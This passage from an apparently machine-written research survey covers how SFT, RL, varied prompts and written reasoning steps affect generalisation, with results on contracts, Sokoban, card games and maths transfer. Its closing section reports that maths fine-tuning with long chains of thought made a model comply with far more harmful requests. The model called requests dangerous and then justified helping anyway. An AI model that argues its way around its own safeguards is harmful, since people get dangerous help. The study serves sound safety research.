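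On this last dataset, the added inferences improved accuracy somewhat on rephrased training facts, the closest thing to an ID test, and much more on reversals and syllogisms. This narrowed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. The added inferences helped little when the only training fact about a category was the larger category it belonged to. Even putting the documents in the prompt barely helped with these categories.

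Training on each sentence separately worked better than training on whole expanded documents. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that when a document states a fact twice in different words, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second. However, splitting the original documents without adding inferences sometimes made results worse.

This may not count as better generalisation. The expanded data may contain the reversal that the test asks for, which would give the test item a semantic duplicate in training. The model hasn't necessarily become better at reversing new facts. This hardly matters to someone who wants a model to know the contents of certain documents. Lampinen gave VentureBeat the example of a company document that describes XYZ as an internal tool for analysing data, and an employee who asks which internal tools exist for data analysis.

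Coverage is a bigger practical problem, because nobody can write out every consequence of a large collection of documents. Even in Venuto and Venuto's small world, 4,000 facts form 80,000 two-step chains and 1.6 million three-step chains, so someone has to choose which consequences to include. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only Gemini models, although the method did work on a smaller version of the same model.

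### From invented facts to legal contracts

In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built multi-hop training data from real documents on a much larger scale. They took 510 legal contracts, extracted short questions and answers from each clause, and linked related concepts into a graph. They linked two concepts only if their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.90, so that the concepts were related but didn't repeat the same standard clause. A search then found chains of up to eight concepts, and a teacher model wrote one question and answer for each chain.

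Only 22.0% of the teacher's outputs passed an automatic format check when it received random chains, compared with 94.5% when it received chains from the graph. Chen and colleagues used the resulting 80,000 training examples to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3-32B, one with Gemini as the teacher and one with DeepSeek. The table shows token F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, for the base model and both fine-tuned versions.

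| Test | Base model | Gemini as teacher | DeepSeek as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, questions by Gemini | 21.7% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Contracts, questions by DeepSeek | 19.0% | 39.3% | 37.2% |
| HotpotQA | 23.0% | 23.5% | 23.6% |
| MuSiQue | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.6% |

Scores rose by 17 to 20 points on the contract tests, but by at most 0.6 points on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which are multi-hop benchmarks on general knowledge. The MuSiQue gains weren't statistically significant.

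Chen and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught the model the style of legal answers. Their citation results support this. The training answers ended with identification numbers for the relevant clauses, and fine-tuning with Gemini's examples raised the share of answers containing such numbers from 54% to 89%, but the model still cited fewer than 3% of the correct clause numbers. When the researchers added contract text to the prompt, where real citations would have been most useful, only about 8% of answers contained any citation.

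The design of the contract test supports the same conclusion. Its questions came from contracts that weren't in the training data, and the model had to answer without seeing those contracts. It couldn't have learned their particular terms from fine-tuning, so the improvement probably came largely from knowing what contracts usually say and how the teacher phrased its answers.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the number of examples mattered more than the quality of the chains. With 18,000 examples each, the model scored 22.5% with random chains and 22.7% with graph chains. Neither score was much above the base model's 21.7%, so this comparison could hardly have shown an effect of quality. One pass through the data in batches of 64 takes about 280 updates for 18,000 examples and 1,250 for 80,000, so some of the gain from using more examples may have come from the extra updates.

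The model may have learned something about combining facts even though its scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue stayed flat. Those questions require facts about films, people and places, which legal training doesn't supply, so better reasoning couldn't have helped much if the model didn't already know them. A more informative test would require the model to combine clauses from the contracts it had trained on, after confirming that it could recall each clause separately.

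That check is easy in a laboratory, where researchers know every fact in the data and which ones have appeared together. It is much harder with contracts that repeat the same clauses in slightly different words. The placeholder format is also difficult to use with natural language because the position of the second relation varies, as in "Barack's wife was born in" and "the woman whom Barack married was born in". Written-out inferences don't depend on position, so Lampinen and colleagues' method looks the easiest of these to apply to ordinary documents, but their evidence comes almost entirely from invented facts.

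## Varied instructions and written reasoning steps

A training set can lack variety in its instructions as well as in its combinations of facts. If every prompt states the same rules, a model can learn the task without using them, and it then fails when the rules change. This problem accounts for much of the evidence for the popular claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

### A card game with changing rules

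*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) bases the claim in its title partly on General Points, a game in which the model must make 24 from four playing cards, using each card's value exactly once. Given a king, a 6, a 4 and a 2, it could write 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 = 24 if face cards count as 10. If the king counts as 13, that equation no longer works, but 13 × 2 − 6 + 4 = 24 does. The prompt always states how face cards count. During training, they all counted as 10, and in the OOD test, jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13.

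The other task was finding a route through real city streets. The model gave compass directions such as "north" in training, but had to use relative directions such as "left" in the OOD test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 11B with some SFT. They then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows OOD accuracy, per game for General Points and per move for navigation.

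| Task | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| General Points, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT lowered OOD accuracy in all four cases and RL raised it. The same happened when the task's appearance changed instead of its rules. For example, after training on black cards, accuracy on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

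But RL gained only three or four points under the new card values, and the gain depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from the checker. OOD accuracy on the text version rose by 0.5 points with a single attempt and by 6.0 with up to ten. RL also needed SFT first, because the original model's answers were too rambling for the checker to score. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a heavily over-trained SFT checkpoint, it couldn't restore OOD accuracy.

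The navigation result is also suspicious because a model that chooses the right move 81% of the time is unlikely to lose nearly all its ability to tell directions through more training on navigation. It might instead have kept answering "north" when the prompt asked for "left".

### Right moves, wrong names

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on General Points and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. For Sokoban, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,981 examples, each pairing a board with the correct next move. Every board was a 6 × 6 grid with one box, and every prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right".

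After this training, Qwen solved 98% of new puzzles of the same kind, but none when the prompt renamed the moves as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. Accuracy on the renamed puzzles usually rose briefly before collapsing, much like the early peak in OOD accuracy that Jin and colleagues saw during SFT.

Lin and colleagues then built "fake environments," in which the prompt told the model to answer with numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, close to their in-distribution scores. The models could still plan, but they no longer followed the prompt's names for the moves.

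On General Points, Llama's accuracy fell from 71% to zero when face cards counted as 5. It scored 68% on a test that stated a new rule but scored answers by the old one, which suggests it was still using the old card values. Qwen solved 23% of games under the new rule and only 1% on the test scored by the old one, so using the old values can't explain most of its errors.

The SFT loss does not reward a model for using an instruction that never changes. If every prompt lists the same four moves, the board alone determines the reference answer, so a model that ignores the list achieves the same loss as one that uses it. The early checkpoints followed the renamed instructions fairly well, so the models lost this ability during training.

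### Random names for the moves

The remedy was to vary the prompts. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. A model that plans perfectly but ignores these definitions can do no better than choose among the four words at random, which gives an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, per move. To reduce the loss further, it has to use the definitions.

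The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen solved after each kind of training. "Old names" is the fake environment.

| Training | ID | Renamed moves | 10 × 10 grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes | Old names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Written steps | 100 | 22–80 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
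| Written steps, varied prompts | 100 | 97–100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 55–76 | 34 | 36 | 10 | 0 |

With varied prompts and no written steps, accuracy on renamed moves rose from zero to an average of 88%, and the gap between it and ID accuracy shrank from 98 points to about 3.

Varied prompts also lowered ID accuracy by 7 points and average accuracy on the three harder tests by nearly 8, so the gap between the two stayed at about 59 points.

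On General Points, the researchers varied the value of the face cards, counting them all as 8 or all as 9, for example. Llama's accuracy with face cards worth 5 rose from 0% to 64%, and its ID accuracy rose from 71% to 82%. When face cards were worth 12, it solved only 10% of games. It had learned to read the rule but not to calculate with numbers above 10, which had never appeared in training.

In a sense, varied prompts bring the test into the training distribution, since the model now practises reading the definitions. But the tests used digits, letters and symbols, whereas the Sokoban training used words. A model that can accept any names for the moves has learned something more useful than four additional vocabularies.

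Another possible remedy is to keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model. Lin and colleagues tried this by penalising changes in the weights, but it helped less than varied prompts. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of puzzles with renamed moves, but its ID accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. With varied prompts, accuracy on the same puzzles was 85% to 91%, with almost no loss of ID accuracy.

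### Written steps for harder puzzles

Varying the instructions did not help with puzzles harder than those in training. To help with these, the researchers added a chain of thought to each training answer. To produce the reasoning, they trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with reinforcement learning, sampled 16 answers for every training question, and kept the reasoning from the correct ones.

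With written steps, Qwen's accuracy on two-box Sokoban rose from 35% to 57%. On General Points, when at least one card had a value from 14 to 19, Llama's accuracy rose from 2% to 80%. Writing out steps means a model can test one combination after another, with only short arithmetic for each, whereas a model that must give the equation immediately has to find it without trying any out.

Written reasoning steps alone weren't enough for Qwen to handle renamed moves reliably in Sokoban, where its accuracy ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the names. The steps also lowered its accuracy on the larger grid with one box from 64% to 53%. Combining the steps with varied prompts gave the best Sokoban score in every column that measures genuine success.

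On General Points, by contrast, written steps alone were almost enough for the model to handle changed rules. Qwen scored 90% when face cards were worth 5, and adding varied prompts raised this only to 93%. Perhaps the written reasoning tended to start by converting the cards to numbers, which would make the model use the rule, but the experiment didn't test this.

Games with five cards remained difficult. The combined method scored 29% with Qwen and 23% with Llama. This was the only test on which RL did better, scoring 37% with Llama.

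### How good was the RL baseline?

The combined method beat RL on all the other ID and OOD tests. Lin and colleagues conclude that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL with the right data, but this conclusion is less certain than their explanation of the renamed moves.

The RL baseline was weak. On Sokoban, Llama solved only 43% of ID puzzles after RL, compared with 92% after SFT on answers alone. The reward may partly explain this, because it gave full credit only when the model's move matched the reference solution. Many boards allow more than one good move, and accepting any correct answer is supposed to be one of RL's advantages.

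The comparison also isn't quite between SFT and RL, since the written steps came from a model trained with RL on the same tasks. The recipe moves the RL to another model and then copies the result. (This may still be a bargain for anyone who wants to fine-tune several models.)

The researchers chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, including the OOD ones, which someone with only ID data couldn't do. The study covers two tasks and two models.

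The finding about instructions still holds. Changing only the prompts, with the same loss function, model and boards, raised accuracy on renamed moves from zero to nearly 90%, so the SFT objective can't have caused the models' failures on those moves.

### Why written steps can extend to longer problems

A long problem may consist entirely of short steps that the model has practised. For such problems, Liang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss using a simple argument about the first mistake. This is the same bound introduced earlier for new combinations of steps.

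Suppose each step of the solution has $k$ tokens, and the model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. If it writes a wrong token, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The average loss per token on a step with an error is therefore at least $(\ln 2)/k$, so a low average loss implies that errors are rare.

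Until its first error, the model's text is identical to the correct solution, so it is working from correct inputs. The final answer can be wrong only if some step contains a first error. Adding up the chances for the separate steps gives

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le \frac{k}{\ln 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} (R_i + d_i)$$

where, as before, $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$ in training and $d_i$ is the allowance for a step that has changed. Multiplying the right-hand side by $B$, the maximum loss per token, gives the earlier bound on the expected loss of the final answer.

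In an invented example, a model applies three operations in turn to the sequence αβγδ. Reversing it gives δγβα, swapping α with β and γ with δ then gives γδαβ, and moving the first symbol to the end gives δαβγ. Each step produces four tokens, so $k = 4$. Suppose the expected losses for the three steps are 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005, and all three steps are the same as in training, so every $d_i$ is zero. The chance of an error is then at most 1.2% at the first step, 1.7% at the second and 2.9% at the third, so the final answer is wrong at most 5.8% of the time. If $B$ is 4.6, the expected loss on the final answer is at most 0.27.

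Now suppose the last operation appears in an unfamiliar form, with $d_3 = 0.02$. The limit on wrong answers rises to 17.3%, even if the model is as good as before at everything it practised.

The limit also rises with the number of steps. With the same average loss, it would be 58% wrong answers for thirty steps and 100% for sixty, which rules nothing out. Liang and colleagues show that this growth cannot be avoided in general, using a task in which any single error makes the final answer wrong.

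They also bound the error from limited training data. With $n$ training examples for each step, this error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T/n}$. It grows more slowly than $T$ because the same model handles every step and can learn from all the examples together. But the full bound also increases with the number of trainable parameters, and for a modern language model it is far too large to predict actual accuracy.

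The argument also requires each step to have access to all the information it needs. The theory doesn't cover RL or methods that search among several solutions. It also assumes that the model's steps follow those of a reference solution, so if the hard part of a problem is deciding what to do next, that decision must be familiar. That decision is unfamiliar in OMEGA's polynomial with no rational roots, because nothing in the training problems suggests the substitution that solves it.

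### Longer chains in practice

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues created Atom-Task, which applies five operations, including the three in the example, to sequences of Greek letters. Each question lists the operations in order, so the model doesn't have to work out a plan. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on datasets with about 5,000 steps in total each. The table shows accuracy on chains of different lengths.

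| Training examples | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three- and five-step chains | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three-step chains | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Written steps made an enormous difference. A model trained on three-step chains solved 79% of nine-step problems with them and 5% without.

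The weakest result with written steps came from training on single steps, although the theory describes this case most directly. If the model's 91.8% accuracy on three-step chains came from the same small chance of error at each step, it should have solved about 77% of nine-step chains, but it solved only 22%. The later steps of long chains must therefore have been harder than the practised ones. This is plausible, because a long chain carries a longer list of remaining operations, and one of the operations doubles the length of the sequence. These changes would make $d_i$ in the bound larger than zero. Even a few short chains in the training data probably help by giving the model examples of steps from the middle of a chain.

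In another experiment, similar to the tests with isolated facts, the researchers removed one operation from all the multi-step training examples but kept it in the single-step ones. When the missing operation was reversal, the model solved 92.7% of seven-step problems with written steps, compared with 16.0% without them. Across the five operations, average accuracy with written steps was 85.4%. With written steps, the model could therefore use a skill in a chain after practising it only on its own.

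In these examples, each written step repeated the current sequence and the operations still to be done. Liang and colleagues removed this record of the current state from the steps and retrained the models. Accuracy fell only slightly on three-step problems, from 96.9% to 95.6%, but dropped from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems. The model could still look up the original list in the question, but it had to work out how far it had got, which becomes harder as the chain grows.

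Errors in the training examples had surprisingly little effect. Models trained on three-step chains were still about 90% accurate on seven-step chains when a fifth of the steps in their training examples had two of their four parts deleted or altered.

The tests on ordinary mathematics are less informative about OOD generalisation. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 64.4% to 79.2%, while fine-tuning on answers alone lowered it to 19.4%. When the researchers selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, accuracy stayed between 78.6% and 79.5%. However, they acknowledge that the training data and GSM8K belong to the same family of problems, so these shifts may have been very mild.

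### How many steps to write down

If written steps help, leaving some out should do harm. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in the training data for three kinds of problem. The first was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. In the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, one longest increasing subsequence is 3, 4, 5, so the answer is 3. The second was to count the routes to a given position when some positions are blocked and each move covers one, two or three places. The third was to recover linear equations from examples and apply them to new values.

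They trained small transformers from scratch on the first two problems and fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on two versions of the third.

| Problem | Answers only, ID | Answers only, OOD | All steps, ID | All steps, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Counting routes | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Equations, version 1 | 39% | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Equations, version 2 | 49% | 13% | 95% | 91% |

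Wang and colleagues describe the models trained on answers alone as nearly perfect in-distribution, but in the table this is true only for the subsequence problem. It also became true for counting routes when they increased the training data to as many as 10 million examples. OOD accuracy on these two problems still levelled off at about 30%, so the extra data mostly widened the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy.

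The OOD problems in these two tasks had lengths between those used in training. For the subsequence task, the training lists had 4 or 16 numbers and the test lists had 10. For counting routes, the training lengths were 20 and 40 and the test length was 30. This makes the failure without written steps more striking, because the model couldn't handle a length between two it had trained on. But the success with written steps on these tasks is not evidence about problems longer than those in training.

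To vary the level of detail, the researchers randomly deleted steps from the training solutions. Models that saw at least 70% of the steps generalised best, while keeping only 30 to 50% reduced OOD accuracy. This fits the argument about familiar steps, because when a solution skips a step, the model has to do two steps at once, and there are many more possible pairs of steps than single steps.

Repeating information also helped on the first version of the equation problem, where restating the relevant conditions at each step raised OOD accuracy from 12.6% to 94.7%. But accuracy on the training problems rose too, from 43.6% to 97.4%, so the model hadn't properly learned the task without the repetition.

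Detailed reasoning steps make answers longer, which takes more computation every time someone uses the model. The reasoning in these experiments follows a fixed format that a program can generate, unlike the long traces common in mathematics training.

### When written reasoning fails

In some experiments, written steps hardly help outside the training distribution. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that such reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained small models from scratch to apply two kinds of operation to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate string.

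The models got every problem completely right on the combinations used in training. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, where 0.01% of solutions were completely correct.

When the missing pair was two shifts, the models wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then gave the wrong final answer. In another experiment, the models trained on only one order of the two different operations and were tested on the opposite order. They always reached the right answer, because these operations give the same result in either order, but they wrote the wrong intermediate string because they followed the procedure they had practised instead of the one the question asked for.

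This is good evidence that a fluent chain of reasoning needn't reflect the problem in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that written steps can't support new combinations, because the training data had little variety. In the three of four possible pairs used for training, a letter replacement always followed when the first instruction was a shift. A model could therefore ignore the second instruction whenever the first was a shift and still fit the training data. That would produce exactly the observed errors, and it is the same problem as the fixed move names in Sokoban.

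Other failures fit this explanation. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters so that the answer had four. Models trained on a single number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting a stray token into the question also reduced accuracy, especially when the token was among the letters or the names of the operations.

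Zhao and colleagues could quickly repair the failure on new combinations by fine-tuning on data that included a few examples of the new combination, with a share of about 0.015% generally being enough. They take this as a sign that the models depend on having seen similar patterns. It also suggests that the models already had most of the necessary skill, since so few examples could hardly have taught them an operation from scratch.

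Their theoretical argument is also inconclusive. It bounds the test loss by the distance between the distributions of complete training and test problems, so it shares the weakness of classical guarantees of this form. If every test problem uses a combination that never occurred in training, the distance is at its maximum and the bound allows any loss. Liang and colleagues avoid this by comparing single steps instead of complete problems.

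An experiment on two-hop questions gives the opposite result from the letter puzzles. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of invented world as the grokking experiments. Small transformers again failed to combine isolated facts when they had to answer immediately. When trained to write the bridge before the answer, they became nearly perfect on these OOD questions and learned faster.

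When the model writes out the bridge, it no longer has to find an isolated fact in the upper layers. Once it has written that Barack's wife is Michelle, her name passes through the lower layers like any other word in the prompt, and the model can look up her birth year where it learned it.

Yao and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, so pretraining can't explain why their results differ from those on the letter puzzles. Pretraining doesn't remove the weakness either, since Zhao and colleagues saw similar declines after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on their puzzles. The difference more likely comes from the variety of the training data. With 200 relations in many different pairs, a model can't predict the second relation from the first and has to read it. Repeating the letter experiment with, say, 20 operations and only some of the pairs left out would test this.

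## From mathematics training to other kinds of reasoning

Most of the experiments so far kept the same kind of task and changed its wording, its length or the way its parts combined. Developers often hope that training on one kind of task will also improve performance on others. They train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and they want the models to get better at programming, science and planning as well.

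In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer from mathematics to other tasks in more than 20 open models fine-tuned for reasoning. Models trained with RL mostly kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while models trained with SFT often got worse at ordinary tasks such as answering questions about a conversation.

Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or RL with a reward for correct answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

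| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tests that need little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

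Both methods raised the mathematics average by more than 20 points, but only RL improved programming. SFT's gain on the four other reasoning tests came almost entirely from ACPBench. On the remaining three, SFT raised the average by 0.9 points and RL by 9.5. The RL model's output probabilities also stayed closer to the base model's, as in the studies of forgetting.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. They average each model's relative gains over the base model on the other reasoning tests, then divide by its average relative gain on mathematics:

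$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

The index can be misleading. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long thinking, had an index of 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, although the RL model scored higher on three of the four tests. The SFT model's index was so high because the model had improved little at mathematics, which made the denominator small, and because its rise on ACPBench from 10.7% to 69.3% counted as a gain of 548%.

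### Limits of transfer from RL

RL's advantage does not extend to every domain. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open RL models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

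Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains. Outside their domains, three models lost more than 23 points each, and the other fifteen gained 1.3 points on average.

The controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues is more informative. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the same RL settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on the other tests overall. It improved at code, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tests. The difference between ID and OOD gains grew during training and then levelled off. Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so OOD accuracy doesn't always fall.

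Their explanation is that mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, whereas legal and medical questions require broad knowledge and judgement. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems is harder to explain, because it got better at mathematics but significantly worse at knowledge-intensive tests. They suggest that it improved at mathematics because unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning. But Qwen2.5 models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, and the starting model here is also a Qwen model, so the gain may have little to do with the content of the training problems.

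The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RL on mathematics raised scores by 11 points in programming but by fewer than 3 on the healthcare exams.

### A dip and a recovery

SFT may have looked worse than it is because training stopped too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through this data, which took 80 updates, the model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at some other tasks and worse at others, much as Huan and colleagues had found.

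They then trained for eight passes. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds. IFEval checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions. The last column gives the average answer length on LiveCodeBench.

| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 800 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 14,700 |
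| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 16,600 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 12,600 |

Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery". A researcher who stopped after 80 updates would report a gain of 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench and a loss of 6 points on IFEval. With eight times as much training, the gains were 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 4 points on IFEval.

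Longer answers may explain the dip. By update 20, the average answer on MATH500 had grown from 1,100 tokens to 22,700, and the limit was 32,768. Many answers probably reached the limit before giving a solution, as one of the paper's examples from update 40 did. The model seems to have learned to write at length before it learned to finish its reasoning, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that it had forgotten how to program.

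Jin and colleagues saw the reverse on the card game, where OOD accuracy peaked early in SFT and then declined. The card game had a single set of rules, which a model can learn to assume. The mathematics problems were far more varied, and their long solutions took longer to learn.

The size of the generalisation gap depends on which mathematics test is used. The MATH500 score exceeded the LiveCodeBench score by 40 points before training, 49 after one pass and 41 at the end, so this gap hardly changed overall. But MATH500 scores had little room to rise. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 66.0%, and with AIME as the ID test, the gap widened by 34 points. Either way, the model became much better at programming without any programming examples in its fine-tuning data.

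Other base models also improved, though less uniformly. Granite-4.1-8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 7.8% to 0.2%, then rose to 43.8%. Its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end.

### Repetition and overfitting

Eight passes involve more updates than one, so the recovery could come from the extra updates or from seeing the same solutions again. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000. Both used 640 updates of the same size. Repetition did better on nearly every test. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were 59.9% with repetition and 46.8% without it, and on LiveCodeBench they were 51.7% and 45.4%.

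More training eventually did harm, but only under aggressive settings. With 16 passes over the data and a learning rate that declined over time, most scores held steady or kept rising. When the learning rate stayed constant, some OOD scores fell late in training. When it was also twice as high, mathematics scores and a broad range of OOD scores fell, and answers grew longer again. A developer who tested only mathematics would have noticed the harm at the higher constant rate but might have missed it at the lower one.

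### Which solutions the model learns from

The dip-and-recovery experiments used solutions that show a model trying ideas, checking them and backtracking. Ren and colleagues also trained on three other datasets of about the same size. The first kept the same problems and final write-ups but removed the thinking before each write-up. The second paired the same problems with human solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are short and sometimes skip steps. The third used Countdown, an arithmetic game about combining given numbers to reach a target, again with long chains of thought.

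The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B after eight passes. The second row differs a little from the earlier averages because it comes from a single run. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options.

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long chains of thought | 95.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
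| Mathematics, final write-ups only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long chains of thought | 91.5% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

Training on the NuminaMath solutions lowered accuracy even on MATH500, so this model didn't simply get better at mathematics and worse at everything else. An experimenter who used only this dataset might still conclude that SFT generalises badly.

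Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the low quality of the solutions. A Qwen model may also learn more easily from another Qwen model's solutions than from human writing. A shared model family can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same ranking appeared with InternLM2.5-20B, which scored 57.9% on MATH500 after training on the Qwen write-ups and 45.7% after training on the NuminaMath solutions.

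Training on Countdown, a game that needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, raised the MATH500 score by nearly 14 points, more than training on real mathematics problems with short solutions did. The game can't have taught the model geometry or algebra. Ren and colleagues think the model transfers the procedure of breaking a problem into parts, checking each result and backtracking after a mistake. InternLM2.5-20B gained less than one point on MATH500 from the same data, perhaps because it knew less mathematics to apply the procedure to.

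Transfer also works from code to mathematics. After training on 20,480 programming problems, Qwen3-14B scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench and 60.3% on AIME 2024. The model trained on mathematics scored 55.1% and 66.0% on the same benchmarks. Each model beat the other in the domain it was trained on, and both scored far above the base model in the domain they weren't trained on.

### Smaller models

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same mathematics data. The 4B and 8B models recovered from the dip but gained less than the 14B model. The 1.7B model fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench.

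Unlike the larger models' answers, its answers never became shorter. At the end of training they averaged 28,900 tokens on LiveCodeBench, close to the limit. The model had picked up the wording of careful checking but could not use the results. In one example, it found the right candidates early on, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

The researchers compared the probabilities that the two fine-tuned models gave to the tokens in 11 long training solutions, to see what the larger model had learned better. The 14B model was especially likely to give a higher probability than the smaller model to words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait".

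The paper's results show that the 1.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, although the paper describes the model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks.

### Loss of safety

Training on mathematics also changed how models responded to harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 requests for help with harmful activities such as cyberattacks and financial crime, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% after training on long chains of thought. When the thinking was removed from the training data, the trained model fully complied with only 23.3%.

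Both datasets contained the same problems and final solutions, so the chains of thought must account for most of the difference. In many of the harmful answers, the fine-tuned model first described the request as dangerous or illegal, then justified helping, for example by calling the answer educational. A rule-based detector found such reasoning in 67.3% of the answers after long-chain training, compared with 6.3% for the base model.

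Better answers in general can't explain the rise in compliance, although the judge might rate fuller answers as more compliant. Training on the write-ups alone improved answers to ordinary requests more than long-chain training did, with little loss of safety. Ren and colleagues suggest that persistence has transferred from mathematics. A model that has learned to look for ways around obstacles in a mathematics problem may also look for ways around its tendency to refuse.

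### Matching the number of rollouts

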